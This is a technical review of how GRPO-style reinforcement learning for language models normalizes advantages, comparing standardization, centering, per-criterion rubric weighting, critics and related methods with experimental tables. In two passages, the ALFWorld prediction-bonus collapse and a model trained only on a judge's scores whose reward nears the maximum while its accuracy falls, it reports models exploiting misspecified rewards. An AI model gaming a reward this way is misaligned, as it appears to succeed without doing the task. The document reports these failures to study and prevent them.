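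The table shows the Brier loss after 39 training steps. The Brier loss is the squared difference between each option's reported probability and the outcome, summed over the options, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

| Reward | Brier loss: standardized | Brier loss: centered | Invalid forecasts: standardized | Invalid forecasts: centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
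| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model had a loss of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division seems to have made its forecasts worse. With the log score as the reward, the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome was about 21 percent with centering and 12 percent with standardization.

Invalid forecasts explain part of the gap with the Brier reward, because each one counts as a loss of 2. Excluding them halves the gap, leaving losses of roughly 0.71 with standardization and 0.67 with centering. With the log reward, excluding them hardly changes the gap, so the log-reward runs give cleaner evidence. Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs, and found that removing the division significantly improved both the Brier and log scores, whichever of the two served as the reward.

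Most of the loss was in reliability, the match between reported probabilities and actual frequencies. The models trained with standardization were too confident, as in the two-outcome experiments. Their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones declined much less. Accuracy didn't differ significantly with either reward (p = 0.099 and 0.114), though a modest difference is still possible.

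The formula assumes that all the rollouts in a group have the same evidence, but these agents ran their own searches and often read different articles. The experiment therefore shows that the harm also occurs when this assumption does not hold.

### A small bonus that took over training

Dividing by the spread can also enlarge a reward that the developer meant to keep small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. Completing the task earned 10 points. At every step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and its reward rose or fell by up to 0.1 points as its predictions became more or less accurate. These changes largely cancelled over a game, so the bonus could alter the total by at most 0.1 points.

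The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed the task, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Extra reward | Advantage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standardized | 49.5% |
| Prediction bonus | Standardized | 1.0% |
| Prediction bonus | Centered | 51.6% |
| None | Centered | 52.6% |
| Prediction bonus, without groups in which every attempt failed | Standardized | 39.6% |
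| Random numbers with the same variance as the bonus | Standardized | 23.4% |

When every attempt in a group fails, standardization can turn the bonus into a full-sized advantage for predictable attempts. An agent that keeps to familiar situations completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures and the bonus has more influence on training. By the end of training, the agent predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and never completed a task.

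A smaller bonus didn't help, because the division cancels the coefficient. Success ended at 0 or 1 percent with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too. In one run, the researcher switched off the division after success had been at zero for 70 steps, but the agent didn't recover because there were no successful attempts left to reinforce.

Adding random numbers to the reward directly tests the effect of amplified noise. The agent couldn't learn to influence the numbers, so training never got stuck at zero, but performance still fell by 26 percentage points. This is stronger evidence about noise than the reward-model experiment, because here the researcher knew that the extra reward contained no information.

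The setup was unusually vulnerable because it standardized up to 200 steps together, which allows advantages as large as 14. With one reward for each of the four attempts, no advantage could exceed 1.5, although the division would still cancel the coefficient. Most versions also had only one run. The averages have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the collapse is clear, but the differences among the three versions near 50 percent are not.

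A separate test on 140 games found a larger benefit from removing the division, even without the prediction bonus. Success was 57.9 percent with centering and 42.9 percent with standardization. The ordinary reward also included a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which the division may have enlarged in failed groups in the same way.

### When is the division harmless?

Dividing by the group's spread is least likely to do harm when it can't greatly change the relative weight of the groups. Right-or-wrong rewards in moderately sized groups meet this condition, as long as no small extra reward can give different scores to rollouts that all fail or all succeed. The mathematics experiments, which found little or no effect, mostly fit this description.

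With graded rewards, dividing by the spread can be harmless or even useful if the small differences are real and their exact size matters little, as with the Reddit recommendations. A developer can check whether the differences are real by having the judge score the same rollouts twice. If a rollout's score typically changes by 0.05 between the two scorings, and the scores in a group also differ by about 0.05, the division is mostly enlarging noise. Dividing is much safer for a group with a spread of 0.3 under the same judge.

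When chance affects the outcome, dividing by the spread can change what the model learns even if the judge is reliable. The forecasts received exact scores, but the division still changed the best report because the divisor depended on the outcome. Division leaves the target unchanged only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for three made-up distributions of reports. When the reports were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the standardized advantages closely matched the true ones. When the reports were concentrated around the correct probability, standardization overstated the advantage of overconfident reports. The overstatement was larger when most of the reports were already overconfident.

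## What happens when one score combines several criteria?

Many rewards are sums of several scores. A rubric adds up the scores for its criteria, and a developer may combine a reward for correct answers with one for short answers. The training program can add the scores and then standardize the total within the group, as GRPO does, or standardize each score within the group and then add the results.

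### Adding first or standardizing first

Take a group of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, such as one for correctness and one for format:

| Totals of the two rollouts | Add, then standardize | Standardize each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

When the better rollout earns only one reward, the other reward is the same for both rollouts and contributes zero. When it earns both, each reward contributes −1 to the worse rollout and +1 to the better one. GRPO gives the two groups the same advantages because it computes them from the total rewards alone.

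*GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, argues that a rollout that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums across the whole batch. Each group's sums already average zero, so the batch step only divides every advantage by the same number. In a batch of just the two groups above, ±1 and ±2 become ±0.63 and ±1.26. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. Without the batch step, training occasionally failed to converge.

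Centering without division would also distinguish the two groups, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. *GDPO* counts how many different sets of advantages each method can produce and finds far more with separate standardization. But more distinct values aren't always more informative, and one of the paper's examples is wrong. It describes three rollouts that each earn exactly one of two rewards, so every total is 1, and says that separate standardization gives them nonzero advantages. If rollouts 1 and 2 earn the first reward and rollout 3 earns the second, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41 for the second. With equal weights, each rollout's two advantages add up to zero.

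### Tools, mathematics and code

The tool-use experiment trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The mathematics experiment trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages, which are averages of five runs for tool use and results on the 2024 AIME competition for mathematics.

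| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, 1.5 billion parameters: accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tools, 1.5 billion: correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tools, 3 billion: accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tools, 3 billion: correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
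| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B: accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B: too long | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO and GDPO both lowered accuracy on AIME, presumably because hard problems need long solutions, but GDPO lowered it less. GDPO also compared best with GRPO on AIME. Across the three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one, but it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. The standardization may explain this, because if one rollout in 16 is too long, the length reward alone gives that rollout an advantage of −3.87.

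Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with two rewards, one for the fraction of tests passed and one for correct programs within the length limit. On four test sets, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than those trained with GRPO. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO and GRPO models passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four sets.

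An independent comparison on rubric rewards found a smaller benefit from GDPO. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests with three to five criteria each. The average score on four benchmarks was 54.8 with GRPO, 55.6 with GDPO and 52.9 with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### What happens to the rubric's weights?

Standardizing each criterion separately cancels its weight, just as standardizing a whole score cancels its scale. A criterion weighted 1.0 and one weighted 0.3 end up with the same spread, as long as both vary within the group.

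Suppose four of eight rollouts meet an Essential criterion worth 1.0. One of the other four meets an Optional criterion worth 0.3, and the remaining three meet neither.

| Rollouts | Add, then standardize | Standardize each, then add | Same, with weights of 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that meet only the Essential criterion | +0.98 | +0.62 | +0.89 |
| One that meets only the Optional criterion | −0.50 | +1.65 | −0.21 |
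| Three that meet neither | −1.14 | −1.38 | −1.11 |

Separate standardization gives the largest advantage to a rollout that fails the essential criterion, because no other rollout meets the optional one. The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to multiply each standardized advantage by a weight before adding them. *GDPO* includes this option, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to use a search engine, also takes a weighted sum.

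The weights restore the intended order here, but standardization changes their meaning. The rubric's author chose each weight to reflect how much meeting a criterion is worth. After standardization, the weight applies to one standard deviation of the criterion's score, and the size of that standard deviation varies from group to group. Before weighting, the standardized gap between meeting a criterion and failing it is 2 when four of eight rollouts meet it and 3.02 when only one does.

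Changing the weights may also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In another mathematics experiment, *GDPO* kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers barely changed under either method, and rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25.

Giving the length point only when the answer was also correct worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, changing the weight also had more predictable effects. The rule builds the priority of correctness over length into the reward, so standardization can't cancel it.

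### Correctness and quality of reasoning

The same idea can keep a judge's opinion of the reasoning from outweighing the answer check. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a judge score the reasoning behind each correct answer as 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor problems or 1 for fully correct reasoning. They standardize correctness over the whole group and the reasoning scores over the correct rollouts only, then add the two. Wrong answers get no advantage from the reasoning score, however rigorous their reasoning looks.

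A simpler way to combine the scores is to multiply them and standardize the product. The table compares the two methods for a group of eight:

| Rollouts | Multiply, then standardize | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, with fully correct reasoning | +1.51 | +2 |
| Two correct, with minor problems | +0.30 | 0 |
| Four wrong | −0.90 | −1 |

PAPO puts more weight than multiplication does on the difference between good and flawed reasoning. But the two methods give identical advantages when every answer in a group is correct, because the product then equals the reasoning score. Tan and colleagues partly attribute multiplication's weaker results to such groups, but the methods can only differ directly in groups with both right and wrong answers.

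They trained five models on 20,000 mathematics problems. These are the best accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% |
| Correctness × reasoning | 46.7% |
| Separate standardization, reasoning compared across the whole group | 49.6% |
| Separate standardization, reasoning compared among correct answers (PAPO) | 51.3% |

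So most of the gain over multiplication comes from standardizing separately, and the rest from leaving wrong answers out of the comparison. Across the five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat training on correctness alone in 28 of 30 cases, based on averages of three runs. Late in training, 69 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's rollouts had zero advantage with correctness alone, versus 44 percent with PAPO.

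The extra advantages helped only because the judge's scores contained real information. Replacing them with random scores gave worse results than training on correctness alone. On 332 correct answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.6 percent of the time. But a model trained only on the judge's scores wrote longer and longer answers, and its accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps while its reward approached the maximum.

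With PAPO's equal weighting, a correct answer always has a higher advantage than a wrong one in the groups of eight used here, though sometimes only slightly. In a group of 16, a correct answer can have a lower advantage than a wrong one. If eight answers are correct and only one of them has flawed reasoning, that answer gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for reasoning. Its total of −1.65 is lower than the −1 each wrong answer gets.

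### Standardizing by dimension

A rubric can overweight one aspect of quality because its author wrote many criteria about it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found this in rubrics for chat. As training raised the total rubric score, scores on the conciseness criteria fell because the model listed irrelevant or redundant material to meet more of the other criteria.

Their method sorts the criteria into dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. Within a dimension, the criteria keep the weights that the rubric's author gave them. The method standardizes each dimension's score within the group, averages these scores with equal weight and standardizes the result again. If factual criteria carry eight points and style criteria carry one, style counts for a ninth of an ordinary rubric score but half of this average.

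They trained Qwen3-4B with eight rollouts per prompt and compared the method with ordinary GRPO and with Yang and colleagues' random removal of criteria. The table shows average scores late in training:

| Benchmark | Whole rubric | Random removal, better of two rates | By dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
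| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The total rubric score rose equally fast whether training used the whole rubric or separate dimensions, so slower training doesn't explain the difference. The benefit over random removal nearly disappeared in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced, which fits the explanation that the method corrects lopsided rubrics. The method would be a poor choice for a rubric whose author deliberately gave one dimension most of the weight.

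The last standardization happens within each group, not across the batch as in GDPO. A group of two rollouts therefore gets −1 and +1 whether the better one scores higher on one dimension or on all of them. The gains must come from changing which rollouts training favours within a group, and by how much.

### Standardizing by criterion

In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) standardize each criterion separately and combine the results using fixed weights within each of several capabilities, such as causal explanation. Standardizing could turn a judge's occasional errors into large advantages, so they use a criterion only if its reliability is at least 0.8, at least six of the eight rollouts have valid marks, and the standard deviation of its scores exceeds 5 percent of the scoring range. They also cap each standardized score at ±5.

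Two of these limits had no effect in the experiments. The researchers set the reliability of every science criterion to 1, so none could fail the reliability test. The cap can't apply either, because standardized scores in a group of eight can't exceed 2.65.

The full method also gives extra weight to the model's weakest capability and sometimes steers its answers towards that capability during training. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on ResearchQA from 64.5 to 71.9, compared with 69.4 for a simpler method that averages the standardized criteria. Both methods standardize by criterion, so the comparison doesn't show whether doing so helps. On a development set of 128 questions, removing either the extra weight or the steering lowered the score from 55.4 to about 48.4, while the simpler method scored 54.3. There is no obvious reason for a partial version to do so much worse than the simpler method,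 so Huang and colleagues' results may vary a lot between runs.

### Contradictory and duplicate criteria

Criteria can also cancel one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must decide whether a video clip contains a joke. The clip doesn't contain one, and two criteria rewarded arguments for that conclusion. During training, however, the language model that writes the rubric added word-for-word copies of both as penalties. Three of the original criteria also wrongly assumed that the clip was funny.

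The table shows what happened to the eight rollouts, and what the advantages would have been without the copied penalties:

| Rollouts | Rubric score | Advantage | Without the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that met both copied criteria | 0 | 0 | +1.11 |
| One that met one copied criterion | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| One that met nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.42 |
| Two with half credit on a criterion that assumed a joke | 0.06 | +1.08 | −0.79 |
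| One that met both copied criteria and incurred another penalty | −0.13 | −2.16 | −0.16 |

The contradictory criteria cancelled each other, so the right conclusion earned no net credit. Dividing by the small remaining spread in scores then turned half a mark on a mistaken criterion into a full-sized advantage. With centering alone, that advantage would have been only +0.05, but the right conclusion would still have earned no net credit. Standardizing each criterion first doesn't help, because a criterion and its negative copy still cancel exactly.

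The program had a step for removing useless criteria, but it checked only whether each criterion's marks varied, so it could keep two criteria that contradicted each other. Ong and colleagues use the example to argue for their own method, which compares answers in pairs. They don't measure how often such contradictions occur.

Partial conflicts have a similar effect. In a constructed example from Huang and colleagues, one capability has advantages of +1 and −1, another has mostly the opposite advantages, and a third has advantages of zero. The average of the three has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the final normalization multiplies that average by about 11.

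Duplicates that agree count twice, whether the program adds or standardizes first. Shen and colleagues reduce this double counting with weights based on how much each criterion varies within the group and how little it overlaps with the others:

weight of criterion k ∝ σₖ Σ (1 − ρₖₗ)

Here σₖ is the criterion's spread, ρₖₗ is its correlation with criterion l, and the sum runs over the other criteria. If two of three equally variable criteria are identical and the third is unrelated, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the duplicates together count as one criterion. The program then blends these weights with the ones in the rubric, so a criterion's stated importance still matters. In the main experiment, where the judge compared answers in pairs, the blend averaged 63.0, compared with 60.2 for the rubric's weights alone. But contradictory criteria are negatively correlated, so the formula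 gives them more weight instead of less.

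## Which methods keep more of the absolute score, and what do they give up?

Methods that keep more of a score's level mostly change how noisy the updates are and what happens in groups where every response gets the same score, because changing the baseline hardly affects the average update. Methods that keep the score's unit change how much each prompt counts, and so change what the model learns on average.

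The table shows a batch of two groups, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, 0, 1, 1:

| Subtract | Divide by | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | Group standard deviation (GRPO) | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Group mean | Nothing | −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| Group mean | Batch standard deviation | −0.14, −0.14, +0.14, +0.14 | −1.41, −1.41, +1.41, +1.41 |
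| Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | −0.57, −0.57, −0.32, −0.32 | −0.82, −0.82, +1.70, +1.70 |

The second and third methods keep the tenfold difference in spread between the groups. The third also keeps the difference in average score, so even the best rollouts in the first group get a negative advantage, because they scored below the batch average of 0.325.

### Centering without division

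In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right":

A = r − group mean

The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. This gives the same advantages as subtracting the mean of all G rollouts, multiplied by G/(G − 1). Both methods keep the advantages in the reward's original units but discard the prompt's average reward.

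Dr. GRPO also changes how training treats long answers. GRPO averages each rollout's loss over its tokens, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging. Wang and colleagues note that it also drops the KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The change in averaging probably explains most of that difference, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

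Two studies of graded rewards test division by the standard deviation more directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) centers the scores and multiplies them by a fixed factor of 6. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −3, 0 and +3, while scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Standardization would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both sets of scores. The reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division, but this was the same reward used for training, not a separate measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for faithfully expressing its uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

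In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that when scores within groups stayed far apart, training was about equally efficient and stable with or without dividing by the standard deviation.

The main drawback of centering alone is that rewards with a small spread can have too little influence, as with the format reward in *GDPO*'s tool-use experiment. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the standard deviation as adapting the step size to each prompt. Without this division, the developer has to rely on the learning rate and the optimizer to control the step size.

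*AGPO* (2026), which was tested on search advertising at the Chinese retailer JD, divides by √(σ² + δ²), where σ is the group's standard deviation and δ is a constant. The divisor is close to δ when σ is much smaller than δ, and close to σ, as in GRPO, when σ is much larger. With δ = 0.3, the two groups in the table would get advantages of about ±0.16 and ±0.86.

AGPO also adds a fixed penalty to the advantage of every wrong answer, so a group in which every answer is wrong still changes the model. Unlike a baseline, the penalty depends on the rollout's own score, so it changes the average update. A penalty of size c adds c∇p, where p is the pass rate, which restores some of the ordinary pass-rate objective.

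### One divisor for the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that divide by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. The version for groups subtracts the group mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all the centered scores in the batch. This keeps the advantages at a typical size of about 1 without changing their relative sizes across prompts.

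The divisor is the same for every prompt in a step, but it changes during training. If every group is evenly split between right and wrong answers, the batch standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are ±1. If only a tenth of the groups are evenly split, and the answers within each of the other groups all get the same reward, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 and the advantages in the split groups grow to ±3.2. This partly makes up for the signal lost from the groups that aren't split.

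Hu and colleagues mainly argue that an unusually high score raises its own group's standard deviation and so shrinks its own advantage. They prove that the standardized advantage is therefore a biased estimate of how far a reward lies above its expected value. For the same reason, *Cord* does not divide its advantages by the standard deviation. One rollout has much less effect on the standard deviation when it is computed over a batch of 1,024.

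They tested the group version by training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with Python. The model averaged 24.1 percent on five test sets, compared with 22.6 percent when trained with GRPO and 21.9 percent with PPO. About 70 percent of the gain over GRPO came from AIME 2025 alone, and the two methods also used different estimates of the KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues changed only the divisor in a larger comparison and found a marginal benefit.

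The other method, plain REINFORCE++, subtracts the batch mean as well:

A = (r − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

REINFORCE++ needs no groups, so each rollout can use a different prompt. But its baseline ignores differences in difficulty, so, like a fixed baseline, it adds noise on prompts whose pass rate is far from the baseline. In a test with a preference-trained reward model, the added noise and the benefit of more varied prompts seem to have roughly balanced out. REINFORCE++ with one rollout per prompt scored 46.7 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, GRPO with four scored 46.8, and leave-one-out with four scored 44.6.

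Hu and colleagues also report that batch-wide normalization generalizes better. Their most striking test trained on only 30 competition problems:

| Method | Training problems | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

The 40 percent is surprisingly high. Sixteen attempts can raise a 2.5 percent success rate to at most 40 percent, and only if the model almost never solves the same problem twice. In a more ordinary experiment on the MATH training set, REINFORCE++ scored 2.1 and 1.3 points higher on two harder benchmarks and 1 point lower on MATH-500.

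The recommended rewards for plain REINFORCE++ are −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1. Batch standardization cancels any shift or scaling of the whole batch, so this choice can matter only through the KL penalty, which the method subtracts from the reward before normalizing. Doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers halves the penalty's weight relative to that gap.

*COPO* (2025) keeps GRPO's comparison within the group and gives every rollout a second advantage, equal to the group's mean reward minus a baseline shared by all prompts. If every answer in a group is wrong, this term makes them all less likely. But each rollout contributes only 1/G of its group's mean, where G is the group size, so applying the term to every group adds only 1/G of the ordinary gradient on average, or an eighth with groups of eight.

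### Critics

A critic's prediction can serve as the baseline even for a single rollout:

A = r − predicted reward

Training with a critic keeps advantages in the reward's units, as long as the program doesn't rescale them. It still subtracts an expected score from each reward, but that score is the critic's prediction instead of being calculated from the other rollouts. A wrong prediction adds noise to the updates without changing their average. If the critic predicts 0.9 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, the average squared advantage is 0.73, compared with 0.09 for a correct prediction.

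*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from Mistral AI, tested whether modern critics are worth using. It compared an ordinary critic with a group-mean baseline that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with a privileged critic that sees information hidden from the model being trained. This may include the correct answer, or the other rollouts and their rewards. It can't include the rollout's own later tokens or reward, because the baseline would then depend on the choice it evaluates.

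They also tested a mixture called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × mean of the other rollouts + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the program estimates which ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves the weight for the next batch towards it. The table compares each method's final training reward with the group mean's:

| Task | Ordinary critic | TETHER | Privileged critic |
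|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short puzzles), 8 rollouts | Better | Better | Better |
| CodeIO (predicting programs' inputs and outputs), 4 rollouts | Slightly worse | Equal | Better |
| Sudoku, 4 rollouts | Worse | Worse, but by less | Better |

The privileged critic received the solution in Reasoning Gym and Sudoku. In CodeIO it received only the other three rollouts and their rewards, which are available for any task. The largest improvement over the ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where judging a partly filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle.

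Larger groups would probably not close the gap. For a pass rate of 0.5, the typical error of the leave-one-out mean is 0.19 with eight rollouts and 0.13 with sixteen, but doubling the group size halves the number of prompts in a batch of fixed size. A group mean also can't change over the course of an answer.

The critic needs its own GPUs, but Venkatraman and colleagues gave each method about the same number of rollouts rather than the same amount of computation, so their comparison favours critics. They used 4-billion-parameter models with two or three runs per method, and they measured reward during training rather than performance on separate tests.

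### Remembering earlier results

A program can also learn a prompt's difficulty from earlier visits. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) stores an estimate v of each prompt's pass rate and samples one rollout at a time. The advantage is r − v, which the program then standardizes across the batch. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) describes how the estimate changes afterwards:

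new v = v + (r − v) / (ρN + 1)

N is the number of earlier observations, discounted for age, and ρ is a forgetting factor that falls as the model changes. With N = 4, a new result moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward that result if the model hasn't changed (ρ = 1), and a third of the way if ρ = 0.5. The program calculates the advantage before updating v, so the baseline doesn't depend on the current rollout. The estimate can still be out of date for prompts that rarely come up.

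Other methods combine group statistics with a memory of past rewards. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) averages group means from nearby training steps. KRPO, as summarized in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), estimates both the mean and the variance with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. *AdaGRPO* (2026) supplements the usual advantage with a second one based on the mean and standard deviation of past rewards. It rescales the positive and negative parts of this second advantage because an imbalance between them might make training unstable.

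#### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group means misjudge difficulty and that a record of past results can help. Their theorem compares the centered advantage, r minus the group mean, with the ideal one, r minus the pass rate p. It assumes right-or-wrong rewards and independent rollouts, and covers only groups that are not silent. In those groups, the centered advantage is on average too low if p is below 0.5, too high if p is above 0.5, and correct if p is 0.5. Across all groups, including silent ones, the average error is zero.

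The error comes from selecting groups. With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, about 43 percent of groups contain only failures. Leaving these groups out raises the average group mean from 0.10 to 0.18.

A second result is that correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. At a pass rate of 0.1, a correct answer gets 0.79 instead of the ideal 0.90. But almost all of this shortfall comes from the usual factor of (G − 1)/G, here 7/8, which is the same for every prompt and so doesn't put hard prompts at a disadvantage. Wrong answers in mixed groups get −0.17 instead of −0.10, but the zeros from silent groups bring their overall average to −0.09, which is also 7/8 of the ideal value.

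Yang and colleagues' remedy, HA-DW, tracks the model's recent accuracy over whole batches rather than on each prompt. If a group's mean is below that accuracy by an amount d, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct answers by e^d and those of wrong answers by e^(−d). If the mean is above it, the factors swap. For example, if recent accuracy is 0.5 and one of eight rollouts is correct, the centered advantage changes from +0.88 to +1.27 for the correct answer and from −0.13 to −0.09 for each wrong one, apart from a constant factor. Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward still have zero advantages.

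HA-DW raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 percent with GRPO to 48.7 percent. Replacing the tracked accuracy with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave between 47.8 and 48.1 percent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on tracking accuracy. Since the average over all groups contains no error to correct, the gain probably comes from the extra weight on rare successes and rare failures.

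### Letting reliability set the strength of an update

Standardizing gives an untrustworthy group of scores as much influence as a trustworthy one. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score every rollout twice and use the disagreement to decide how far to trust the result. In their medical experiment, one judge marked answers against a rubric and a second judged them without it. A rollout's reliability was

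w = exp(−2 × max(0, gap/0.1 − 1.645))

where the gap is the first judge's score minus the second's. Reliability is 1 for a gap of 0.1, 0.49 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.07 for a gap of 0.3. It doesn't fall when the second judge is the more generous one.

The program then estimates a separate center for each group, giving unreliable scores less weight, and one scale for the whole batch. The advantage is

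A = (average w in the group) × (w / root-mean-square w) × φ

where φ is the rollout's distance from its group's center, measured on the shared scale and limited to between −1 and 1. If every rollout in a group has a reliability of 0.5, the middle factor is 1 and the advantages are half as large as they would be at full reliability. Relative weights alone would cancel this common doubt. STAR-GRPO therefore discards the level but keeps most of the unit, apart from the limit on large differences.

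Weighting scores before centering also protects the other rollouts from an unreliable high score. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0 and the eighth gets a high score that the second judge doesn't support. GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, and shrinking the eighth's advantage afterwards doesn't change that. In STAR-GRPO, the less reliable the eighth score is, the smaller the penalties on the other seven.

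Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it on HealthBench's hardest questions with a third judge that took no part in training:

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Difference between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |

The model trained with STAR-GRPO scored slightly lower than the GRPO model with its training judge and higher with the independent one, which is what a developer would want. But STAR-GRPO also used a second judge's score for every rollout, which GRPO did not. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shared scale, or whether averaging the two judges' scores would have worked as well. Scoring each rollout a second time also adds computation to training.

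### Keeping only the order

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, take the opposite course and discard the spacing between scores too. The best rollout in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

A = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

A group of four scored 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, and so does a group scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1.

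Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons may reliably identify the better answer, but its scores are noisy and poorly calibrated measures of how much better that answer is. They therefore propose GOPO only for tasks without a verifiable answer.

A comparison of GOPO with GRPO used groups of eight responses, and GPT-5 chose between the two models' outputs at the same training step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summarization and 46 to 59 percent on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's lead on summarization had nearly disappeared by the end of training, when it won 49 to 54 percent of comparisons.

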